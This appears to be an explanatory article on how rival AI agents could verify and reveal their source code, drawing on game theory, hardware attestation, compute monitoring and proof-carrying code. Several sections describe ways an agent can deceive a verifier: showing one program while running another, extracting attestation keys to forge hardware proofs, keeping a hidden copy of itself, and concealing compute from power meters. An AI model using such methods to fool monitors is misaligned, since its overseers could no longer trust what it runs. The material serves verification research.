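# Verifying and revealing source code between rival AI agents

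## The question and the games used to study it

Source code disclosure between AI agents is a problem that spans game theory and computer science. It concerns two agents (programs that act in pursuit of goals) with different goals, each of which could show the other the code that determines its behaviour. Software may be open to inspection in a way that the minds of people exchanging promises are not. Since at least 2008, writers on advanced AI have asked whether two very capable agents could come to trust each other this way, and whether letting a rival read its code makes an agent stronger or weaker.

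### Two agents that could both gain

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to "cooperate" or "defect" without seeing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves a player's goals. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

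An action is a best response if no other action would give the player more against the opponent's action. Here defection is the best response to both cooperation and defection, because it brings 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. This game has only one, mutual defection, and it leaves both players with 1 when both could have had 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes a common reading of the puzzle as a conflict between individual and group rationality, and adds that selfishness is not essential to it. Players who rationally pursue any goals can end up with a worse outcome than they could have had.

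That generality matters for AI agents, whose goals may have nothing in common. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that readers of the traditional story of two arrested criminals feel sympathy for the partner, so they do not really prefer betrayal. In his version, humanity plays against a machine that values only paperclips. Both want a substance that can be used to cure a fatal disease or to make paperclips. Neither side cares what the other gets, and the payoffs already include everything each side does care about.

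### Wei Dai's problem

Yudkowsky's own answer was that he would cooperate with such a machine if and only if he expected it to match his choice. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2009) pointed out in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that an honest agent and a cheat both want their rival to believe "I cooperate if and only if you do", the cheat because a rival who believes it will cooperate and leave the cheat with 6. The listener therefore learns nothing from the announcement alone and has to spend resources on checking it. If checking takes more resources than cooperation would bring, the agents don't cooperate.

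With the payoffs above, two agents that give up on trust get 1 each, and two that verify each other get 5 each minus what each spends on verifying, so neither should spend more than 4. Larger stakes raise this limit in proportion. Dai suspected that even superintelligent agents might be unable to cooperate in a single round unless the stakes were high.

But an inconclusive check can still justify cooperation. Suppose that after the check, an agent assigns probability *p* to its rival matching its choice and 1 − *p* to the rival defecting regardless. Cooperating then brings 5*p* on average, while defecting brings 1 in both cases, so cooperating is better once *p* exceeds 1/5. The threshold depends heavily on the betrayed player's payoff. If that payoff were −20 instead of 0, *p* would have to exceed 0.84.

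Dai had first raised the matter on SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligence, in a message titled "prove your source code", which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 14 July 2008. Tim Freeman replied with a procedure in which an agent hands over its resources to a replacement that both sides have watched being built. Two days after the original message, in *trade or merge?* (2008), Dai compared AI agents to companies that can either trade or merge. Trading requires them to bargain and enforce contracts, and some deals fall through because one side knows things the other does not. Two AIs that merge need only check the new AI as it is built, which Dai thought "much easier" than establishing what code an existing AI is running.

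A reader of Dai's 2009 post proposed judging a rival by its past behavior instead of its source code. The reader imagined an opponent whose earlier one-shot games had ended in mutual defection 87% of the time, mutual cooperation 12% of the time, and a mismatch only 1% of the time, and argued that cooperating with it is obviously right. Dai replied that the record does not show why the opponent cooperated. It might really follow a matching rule, or it might want others to think so, and the difference would appear only in a game whose result stayed secret. Genuine source code would also show how the opponent plays in secret games.

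Repeated play is the other familiar substitute. With these payoffs, steady cooperation against tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, does at least as well as betrayal if each round has at least a 1/5 chance of leading to another. But Dai noted that the verification problem returns when the game is too likely to end or the players care too little about later rounds. In *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky went through the textbook argument that cooperation also fails when the final round is known: in a game of exactly 100 rounds, both players defect in round 100, so neither has future cooperation to protect in round 99, and so on back to the start. Repeated play also doesn't help in a war that destroys the loser, because there are no later rounds.

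Two agents that both defect satisfy the phrase "I cooperate if and only if you do", as a commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* observed. A program that tries to follow the rule "cooperate exactly when our actions match" also runs into a contradiction against a rival that always defects. If it cooperates, the actions differ, so it should have defected; if it defects, they match, so it should have cooperated. An agent needs to learn how its rival's choice *depends* on its own, which the rival's source code might reveal but no single action can.

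### Three questions about a rival's code

"Verifying source code" involves at least three questions, and an agent can answer one well without being able to answer the others.

**Authenticity** is the question of whether the code an agent reveals is the code it runs. *Proof of Collusion* includes an example from a contributor named Nisan, who imagines being an AI that writes a program which cooperates if and only if its opponent does. The AI shows this program to a rival as its own source code, the rival cooperates, and the AI defects. Every statement about the program was correct, but that program did not make the AI's decision. *How could AIs see each other's source code?* treats authenticity as a fact about a physical machine that an observer has to infer from evidence. It also distinguishes the code a machine runs now from the code it will run later, and evidence that a certain program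 is running from evidence that nothing else is running beside it.

An agent that has its opponent's authentic code may still be unable to predict what the code will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives a toy example, a program that cooperates unless it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will defect. If proofs are limited to 10 characters, the program cooperates even with an opponent whose only instruction is to defect, because no proof that short exists. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

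**Should an agent show its code at all?** Even if an agent settles the other two questions, it might still regret showing its code, because the code that proves its good faith may also reveal its weak points, its plans, and the worst deal it would accept.

### What "source code" covers

Critch and colleagues describe source code as a written specification of how a program will behave. They also apply the idea to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. The source code of a hand-written program specifies which steps the computer carries out and under what conditions, and a skilled reader can often follow it line by line.

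For a trained neural network, by contrast, programmers write a fairly short piece of code that specifies how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. Most of what the network does depends on the numbers themselves, called weights, which come out of training and run into the billions or more. Two networks with identical hand-written code but different weights can behave completely differently. To predict what such an agent will do, a rival therefore needs the weights as well as the code, along with anything else that affects the agent's behaviour: its standing instructions, stored memory, settings that govern random choices, and any software that acts on its output.

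Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, raised this as an objection to the whole literature. Much of it is about superintelligent agents proving theorems about each other's code, but the "code" will probably be a neural network, and it is not at all clear that such proofs are computationally feasible. A commenter there questioned whether superintelligences would still be neural networks after AI systems had spent a long time improving AI systems. That reply is speculative, and the objection is a serious one for the networks that exist now. But it applies mainly to predicting what a network will do, since checking that two files of weights are identical is in principle no harder than checking that two pages of text are.

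### Matching pennies and Chicken

The Prisoner's Dilemma makes openness look attractive, since what the players lack is trust. Other games put it in a different light.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

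This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses. No pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by switching. The equilibrium needs mixed strategies, which are rules for choosing at random with stated probabilities. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time and averages a payoff of 0. If a player departs from one half, an opponent who knows this can exploit it. For example, if the row player shows heads 60% of the time, the column player can show tails every time and win 0.2 per round on average.

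A player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability is no worse off if the opponent learns those probabilities, but loses every round if the opponent can read the random numbers that will decide the next coin. So it matters which parts of an agent the opponent can see, and when.

Chicken has two drivers heading straight for each other.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
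| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best by going straight if the other swerves and swerving if the other goes straight. This gives two pure-strategy equilibria, each favouring the driver who goes straight. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time. Each driver's average payoff is then 2, and they crash one time in four.

Chicken is the standard illustration of commitment, which means fixing one's future behaviour in a way the other side can observe and rely on. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other to choose between swerving for 1 and crashing for 0, and gets 4 if the other swerves. This fails if the other driver does not see or believe it. If both drivers do it at once, both get 0. Code that plainly always goes straight would commit a program in the same way, so proof that the code is authentic can support a threat just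 as well as a promise.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, follows the sociologists Macy and Flache in separating two motives for defecting, which is useful for comparing these games. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and "fear" is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both equal 1. In Chicken, with swerving as cooperation, greed is 1 and fear is −1, because a player facing a driver who goes straight does better to swerve.

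The distinction between fear and greed explains why openness alone does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. If an agent proves it will cooperate no matter what, its rival no longer fears defection but still gains by defecting, so the rival's best response is to defect and take 6. The code has to make cooperation conditional to remove that incentive.

### Why secrecy is the usual assumption

In ordinary game theory, players often know the rules and each other's payoffs, but they normally cannot see the other player's choice before making their own. The definition of Nash equilibrium relies on this assumption. To test whether a pair of choices is an equilibrium, the analyst changes one player's choice and holds the other's fixed, which makes sense only if the other player cannot notice the change and react.

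Dai described the assumption in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which is that players find it impossible or impractical to convince each other that their choices are linked. He contrasted it with Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it foresees that the player will leave a second, smaller prize alone. Newcomb's problem assumes the opposite, that the predictor effortlessly sees through every deception. Most real encounters lie between these extremes. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) also observed that applications of game theory often neglect what agents know about each other from outside the game, and they treated programs that can read each other's source code as the limiting case.

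Critch and colleagues, building on earlier work by Moshe Tennenholtz, describe a game between the designers of programs that can read each other. Each designer submits a program, each program receives the other's text, and then each program picks an action. This is a program game, and a program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither designer would gain by replacing their own. A designer who swaps a cooperative program for one that defects can't count on the rival's action staying the same, because the rival program reads the new text and may defect in response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the swap could then lower the designer's payoff from 5 to 1, whereas under secrecy it would have raised it to 6.

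The formal model of Critch and colleagues assumes that every agent has a valid copy of its own source code and that the rules of the game give this copy to the opponent, so Nisan's cheat is impossible there. Rivals in the real world have no such guarantee, and each needs some other reason to believe that the code it received is the code its opponent is running.

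## Proving that the code shown is the code that runs

A cheating agent like the one in Nisan's example can also pass tests. Suppose it shows an honest program, S, but runs a different program, T. T can contain a copy of S and return S's output during any test, so every answer matches what S would give. T can then ignore S's output on the move that matters.

More conversation can't settle the question, so the rival needs evidence of a kind that a machine running T couldn't produce. The main proposed sources of such evidence are jointly supervised construction, secret keys inside chips, direct inspection, and limits on how much the machine can compute.

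### Building the agent in front of its rival

Tim Freeman suggested a procedure to Dai for an agent A that wants to convince agent B that it runs S. The agents jointly monitor the manufacture of a new machine, A′, built to run S. Once A′ is finished, A transfers all its resources to A′ and shuts down.

Freeman's procedure does not show what code A was running before. A may have been a cheat all along, but that no longer matters to B, because A is gone and B saw which code went into the agent that now controls A's resources. Both sides can watch this process from the start, so B does not have to work out what is inside an existing machine.

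That is probably why Dai thought a new agent would be easier to check than an existing one, though he said so only in passing and gave no argument for it. An existing AI runs on hardware supplied by a party with reasons to hide things in it, so an inspector has to rule out every altered chip and hidden store of memory. A new machine can start from blank parts and follow a design that both sides chose because it is easy to inspect.

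The advantage covers only what is monitored. If the chips come from a factory that B did not watch, they may contain hidden circuits. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft about agreements between hostile states, treats every chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made it at home. By that standard, A and B would also have to watch the chips being made, and Dai considered the procedure expensive even without that step.

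When both agents want proof, each has to rebuild itself, and one has to go first. A merger removes the need for either to go first. In the version Dai described in 2008, two AIs build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Companies that merge face the permanent cost of getting managers and staff to act in the company's interest. Dai expected merged AIs to avoid this cost, since one check during construction would be enough. He also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. He noted that this might fail once only two groups remained, because there would be no third party left.

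Dai later wrote a formal version because another participant wanted a model precise enough to program. In it, a construction service accepts a string from each player and builds one machine for each distinct string, using the string as the machine's program. Two players who submit the same string therefore share a machine. Each player then chooses whether to transfer its resources to a machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. Finally, the machines and any players who kept their resources play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

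In the equilibrium Dai described, both players submit the same program and transfer their resources. The program cooperates if everyone has transferred and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the previous section, each player gets 5. A player who submits the common program but keeps its resources, or who submits a different program, gets at most 1, because the machine running the common program then lacks a full set of transfers and defects.

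Mutual distrust is also an equilibrium, because a player can get a payoff of at most 1 if the other player keeps its resources and defects. The service therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The model also assumes that the service builds what the players asked for, which real agents would have to verify themselves.

The obvious way to cheat is to hold something back. Dai addressed the case where an agent transfers nothing by having the two sides program the successor in advance. If only A transfers, the successor acts exactly as A would have acted, and if only B transfers, it acts exactly as B would have. It carries out the joint plan only if both transfer. An agent that transfers therefore loses nothing if the other does not.

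Joint construction can settle what code the successor runs, but it does not reveal whether the old agents kept anything back, and the successor has to be able to tell. Suppose B hands over 95% of what it owns and hides a small data centre with a copy of itself. The successor carries out the joint plan, and the hidden copy gets B's share of the benefits while keeping a private reserve. The much larger successor has little to fear if conflicts depend on size, but if a small force can do decisive damage, the reserve may be worth more to B than the deal.

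Human rivals could use a simpler form of it. A December 2025 research note, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, considers two governments that want to let each other run one approved AI model and nothing else. It proposes putting the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would set up each chip together. The note is about cryptographic alternatives, but acknowledges that this arrangement is simpler.

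### Signed statements from hardware

A commenter on Dai's 2009 post pointed out that Freeman's procedure takes a lot of resources only if every pair of agents has to repeat it. Agents whose hardware already supports remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program it is running, might prove their code with far fewer resources. The commenter's example was RPOW, a digital token system whose server ran on tamper-resistant hardware so that users could check its program. Hal Finney, the cryptographer who created RPOW, said in the same discussion that he was interested in such hardware partly as a prototype for the issues that would arise once agents could prove things about their source code.

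Current systems rely on trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that isolate a program from everything else on the machine, including software under the owner's control. *πCreds* (2026) explains how attestation works in them. The manufacturer embeds a secret signing key in each device. The device measures the code it loads, typically by computing a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the code changes. It then signs its output together with this measurement. A rival can hash the code it was shown, compare the result with the signed measurement, and check that the signature comes from a genuine device. Intel and AMD offer this for whole virtual machines, and Nvidia has extended it to GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. In principle, the measurement could therefore cover a model's weights as well as its hand-written code.

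The proof depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign a statement that a device runs S while it runs T. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that threaten this secrecy. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a computer's memory and the rest of the machine. In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue passively recorded encrypted memory and worked out which contents each encrypted value stood for (Intel, 2025). In Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham interfered with memory addresses and could then read and change protected data. According to KU Leuven, the hardware cost less than 50 euros.

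TEE.fail went further and defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. An agent that owns the server can meet both conditions without much difficulty. The researchers extracted attestation keys from machines that counted as fully trusted and up to date. They could then cheat as in Nisan's example, but on commercial hardware, by running GPU workloads outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

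Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by stressing that both assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware, and *πCreds* notes that chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. That exclusion may be reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its buildings, but between rivals, the party making the claim owns the building and so has physical access to the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) also points out that attestation reports do not identify the machine's operator, so a valid report could come from a guarded data centre or an attacker's workbench.

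*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a form of memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. An older Intel design for consumer machines varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, but it has disappeared from the market, partly because of its effect on performance. The paper concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026. Physically guarding the machines would not stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server processors.

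*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure for the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that signs claims about the chip's use. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key. This design directly targets interposers, but the rivals would still have to agree on a manufacturer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments or their own. For now, attestation is useful evidence when the operator cannot tamper with the hardware, but it is weak evidence about a rival with the skill to do so.

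### Opening the machine, or predicting it

An inspector could also connect instruments to the rival's processor, copy the contents of its memory, and reconstruct the running program from the copy. If the result matches S, the inspector has evidence that doesn't depend on a manufacturer's signature. But if the instruments read memory through the rival's own chips, those chips could send false data, and the copy only shows what was running on the machine inspected. Allowing this inspection is also risky for the rival, particularly if it has no copies elsewhere, although trusted hardware might keep some of its code secret.

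Another method doesn't require the observer to look inside the rival. The rival hands over its code and current state, and the observer runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the observer's own hardware, to predict how the rival will respond to various events. The observer then compares these predictions with what the rival does. A mismatch shows that something is wrong with the code, the state or the observer's record of the inputs. A long run of matches is weaker evidence, since T can run S for every ordinary event and depart from it only once.

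The comparison is even harder for neural networks. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different answers, and GPUs change the order depending on their software and workload. If a verifier has to tolerate these small discrepancies, a cheat can use the tolerance to conceal messages or small changes to the program.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the way the work was split between chips and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also built an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces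 the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs, and validated it on a full pass through a language model with 4 billion parameters. The operator needs to record only one additional number per pass, the count of requests processed together, for a verifier to check for an exact match instead of judging similarity.

The method depends on the operator supplying these details. *DiFR* (2025) expects verifiers to keep using statistical tests where providers have different chips and software. Even an exact match proves only that a particular output follows from the declared model and input. The same machine may also have been computing something else.

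### Proving that nothing else is running

Evidence that a machine runs S is easier to get than evidence that it runs only S. One proposal is to use up the capacity S leaves free. If a rival has 100 units of computing power and S needs 60, the verifier demands a constant supply of answers to puzzles that take the other 40 to solve.

Good puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check. In a common kind, the solver must find an input whose hash falls below a set number. If a random guess succeeds with probability *p*, the solver needs 1/*p* guesses on average, while the checker computes a single hash.

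The test is unreliable if the rival has more than the assumed 100 units of capacity. With 130 units, it can run S, answer every puzzle on time and still have 30 left for another program. Correct answers establish only a minimum for the rival's capacity. A secret shortcut also leaves room for another program, since a rival that solves the puzzles with half the expected work frees 20 units. The verifier therefore needs trustworthy figures for the rival's total capacity, the capacity S needs and the capacity the puzzles take up under the best method the rival might know.

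Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested puzzles of this kind on two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the H100. Language models running on the same chip slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. The researchers also filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and issued challenges that required reading it. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory, and a model with 72 billion parameters forced enough data off the chip for the delay to show. But the researchers set no formal threshold for accusing someone of cheating, did not measure how often the test raises false alarms or misses cheating, and describe the results as indications, not cryptographic proof. An undeclared second GPU, identical to the declared one, could also answer the puzzles while the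 declared one did something else.

A proof of secure erasure can also remove a hidden program by overwriting the machine's memory. The operator fills the memory with values that the verifier can predict, and the verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. *Memory Wipes* (samdorey, 2026) reports experiments with a time limit of one millisecond per answer. In that time the main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes, but recomputing a missing value would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers on time must therefore have stored the values, which leaves no room for old data. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes the usual trade-off between speed and coverage in such schemes. One protocol with a formal security proof erases all of a device's memory but needs the most computation, while a faster alternative erases only a small fraction.

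samdorey estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 servers would take about 43 minutes without disks and about 24 hours with them. The operator has to wipe everything at once, since it could otherwise move data from one device to another. Some memory has to keep the operating system and drivers, and samdorey expects to get this below one gibibyte. That would hold roughly half a billion weights at 16 bits each, which is too few for a large language model, but a conventional program that takes over later would easily fit. Wiping existing hardware and then installing S under supervision comes close to Freeman's procedure, except that nobody watched the chips being made.

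Wiping shows only what a machine held at one moment. *notes on software based compute usage verification* explores protocols for continuous checking, which keep the memory full while a permitted program runs. It sketches one for a machine that is supposed to do nothing, but calls this protocol brittle and leaves open whether it would work on an H100 whose owner can shift work to an ordinary processor. The version for arbitrary programs needs a form of code scrambling that would slow the computation enormously, and its security is only conjectured.

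### Accounting for hidden compute

Research on international AI agreements addresses the same problem at the scale of data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide it into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that no undeclared work takes place, in known data centres or secret ones. The same division applies to a rival agent, since even a perfect audit of one machine gives no information about another machine the auditor doesn't know exists. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges this limit for sealed chips, which provide no information about data centres that do not use them.

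Inside a known facility, a verifier can add up the computation it has confirmed and compare the total with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example of why the two may not match. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might honestly declare 10^25 operations when the hardware performed 1.5 × 10^25. The verifier then has to decide whether the extra 0.5 × 10^25 operations were repeated calculations or a second program.

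Every operation uses energy, so a power meter could help check for hidden work without relying on the operator's chips. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter would fail to rule out. The energy an operation uses depends on the data and number format, among other things. On an Nvidia A100, declared 16-bit operations use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, while hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as about 0.51. An operator can therefore cheat by running the declared work on data that needs little energy, letting the verifier assume data that needs more, and using the difference for hidden work.

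Let *h* be the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work occupies. The hidden work has to fit within the unexplained energy and within the free time, which gives approximately

hidden work ≤ the smaller of 2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*),

where 1 stands for everything the chip could do in the period at 16 bits. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle, and the factor of 2 from the higher speed of 8-bit operations. The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where the bound is 1.16. A meter alone therefore cannot rule out a hidden job bigger than the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. The bound assumes that everything goes the cheat's way at once, and in an actual attack the team hid 0.41.

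The verifier could lower the bound to 0.34 by re-running the declared work on its own hardware, but only if it also knew the chip's clock speed, and no deployable method for finding that exists yet. With further restrictions on the hidden work and the chip's idle power, the bound falls to 0.059. Even that figure comes from one type of chip and assumes that the hidden work resembles the AI workloads the team measured.

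Recognising what type of work a GPU is doing seems easier than measuring how much it does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on the electric current that a GPU draws during permitted work, then used it to flag departures from that pattern. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between permitted tasks, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the reference data, the detector can accept later training as normal. The verifier therefore still has to ensure that the operator is honest during the recording, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

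These methods are meant to detect large hidden workloads, but a dishonest agent may not need one. If S is a large neural network, a few lines of code that replace its final answer with "defect" use almost no power, memory or time. To catch them, a verifier has to control the route from the program to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre to record hashes of all traffic. An auditor can later demand the original data and have a secure facility check it. Together with exact re-execution, this would expose the added code, because the message that left the data centre would not match the output of S.

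However, the audit comes after the event. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on deterrence, which removes the incentive to cheat if the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, betraying a cooperator gains 1, so with a 50% chance of detection, a later penalty has to exceed 2. States that expect to keep dealing with each other can impose such penalties, but an agent that has just lost a decisive war can't.

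Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of verification, but they expect that clever operators could get around the technical kinds until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are closer to ready, but they depend on people who know about the violation and might talk. An AI agent that runs its own hardware may have no such people around it. Greater intelligence might produce better verification instruments, but it could also help the other side defeat them.

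### Keeping the code in place

Even a complete inspection goes out of date, because attestation covers only the code a device loaded and a memory wipe covers only the moment of the test. An owner could swap S for T the next day. Monfared and colleagues issue their memory challenges at random times so that an operator never knows when it is safe to remove the test data. Cheating that takes only a moment could still happen between challenges, unless guards or sensors monitor the hardware continuously.

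Freeman's procedure deals with substitution more directly. Once A has shut down and handed over everything, no owner with A's old goals is left to replace the code of A′. The same holds for a merged successor, provided neither side kept a remnant with access to it. In an ordinary exchange of code, both owners still control their machines, so each has to trust the other not to swap in different code before the decisive move.

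A program can still change itself after its owner is removed. If S can rewrite its own instructions or learn from experience, B may know which code A′ started with but not which code it will be running a year later. To find out, B has to work out from the code what S will do with its inputs.

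## Predicting what an agent will do from its code

Even if B has A's authentic code and knows that A cannot replace it, B still has to work out what the code will do in situations that have not come up yet. A general theorem in computer science seems at first to rule this out.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no general method can predict a program's behaviour from its code. His theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, such as "cooperates with B", and not properties of its text, such as "contains the word *cooperate*". If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can read any program's code and always determine correctly whether that program has the property.

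The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm, H, existed, someone could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it stops exactly if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction.

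Now suppose that a judge, J, could always tell whether a program cooperates. To find out whether some program Q stops on input *i*, write a new program, T, with two steps:

1. Run Q on input *i*.
2. Cooperate.

If Q stops, T goes on to cooperate. If Q runs forever, T never reaches its second step. J's verdict on T therefore reveals whether Q stops, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do that for every Q. The argument works for other properties too, with a program that has the property in place of step 2. (If programs that run forever already have the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.)

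Greater intelligence does not help here, since the theorem covers every algorithm. But the theorem assumes programs with unlimited time and memory, and real agents have neither. If A has to move within an hour, B can run A's code on a given input for an hour's worth of steps and see what it does. B cannot do this for every combination of input and internal state, because even a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

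The theorem rules out a judge that works for every program, but the behaviour of a particular program can still be knowable. B can use a judge that answers "cooperates", "does not cooperate" or "don't know", and it can be right whenever it gives one of the first two answers. Type checkers in ordinary programming languages work roughly like this. They accept only programs written in a form that guarantees the absence of certain errors, so they also reject some harmless ones.

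Between rivals, an inconclusive check mostly hurts the agent that wants to be trusted. If B treats every unproved program as hostile, A has a reason to write a program that B can check, with no unbounded loops, no self-modification, and annotations that explain why each part works. Rice's theorem therefore matters most for an agent that wasn't built to be inspected, or one that doesn't want B to understand it.

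### Letting the owner find the proof

A can also do most of the work of checking its code for B by sending a proof with it. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from a source it doesn't trust. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what the program may do. The supplier then sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. From the program it received, the recipient computes a logical formula that, if true, guarantees compliance, and checks that the proof proves this formula.

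Because the recipient derives the formula to be proved from the delivered program, the supplier can't attach a valid proof about some other program. Tampering with the program or the proof will usually make the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the program satisfies the policy anyway. The recipient has to trust only its own checker and the soundness of its policy. It checks the program once, however often the program runs.

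The method relies on a gap between finding a proof and checking one. A solver for logic puzzles gives a small example. Suppose four conditions on two yes-or-no unknowns, *x* and *y*, have to hold together:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

No combination of values for *x* and *y* meets all the conditions, and a short certificate proves it. If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true and condition 2 would then fail, so *x* must be true. Condition 3 then makes *y* true, and condition 4 fails. With 300 unknowns there are 2^300 combinations, and a solver may need a long and ingenious search to find a certificate, but a checker only has to follow the certificate's steps. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compared finding and checking a certificate to finding a needle in a haystack and then confirming that it is a needle.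 He put the length of a proof checker at 300 lines of Python.

So intelligence helps much more with finding proofs than with checking them. A weaker agent can check a proof it could never have found, provided it has time to read it. This is good news for a rival worried about being outwitted, because a formal proof is valid only if each step follows from the rules, however clever the agent that wrote it.

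A supplier could still look for mistakes in the checker. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build proof checkers and prove them correct, then used the checkers to test existing tools. The project found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, some of which wrongly reported that a set of conditions had no solution. A deliberately sabotaged version of one of the project's own checkers, with its exit commands swapped, still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

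Philipp responded by extending the proof to cover the printed verdict and by using two separately written checkers for most kinds of certificate, so that a false certificate has to get past both. In a later round of planted attacks, the verified checkers stopped every one, but the ordinary software that enforced the rules around them failed in six places. B would be wise to keep its checker small and build it without A's help.

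### How well AI systems write verified programs

For a long time, the main weakness of proof-carrying code was that suppliers had difficulty generating the proofs. Necula and Lee called this the method's main practical difficulty in an early paper. AI systems have quickly made generating proofs easier.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean, along with proofs that each program met its specification. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof work to an automatic solver, while Lean requires the model to construct the proof itself. Models usually had five attempts at each task.

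| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The team also tested models on existing programs that lacked only the annotations needed for a proof. The best model in June 2024 succeeded on 68% of these, and the best one in 2025 succeeded on 89%.

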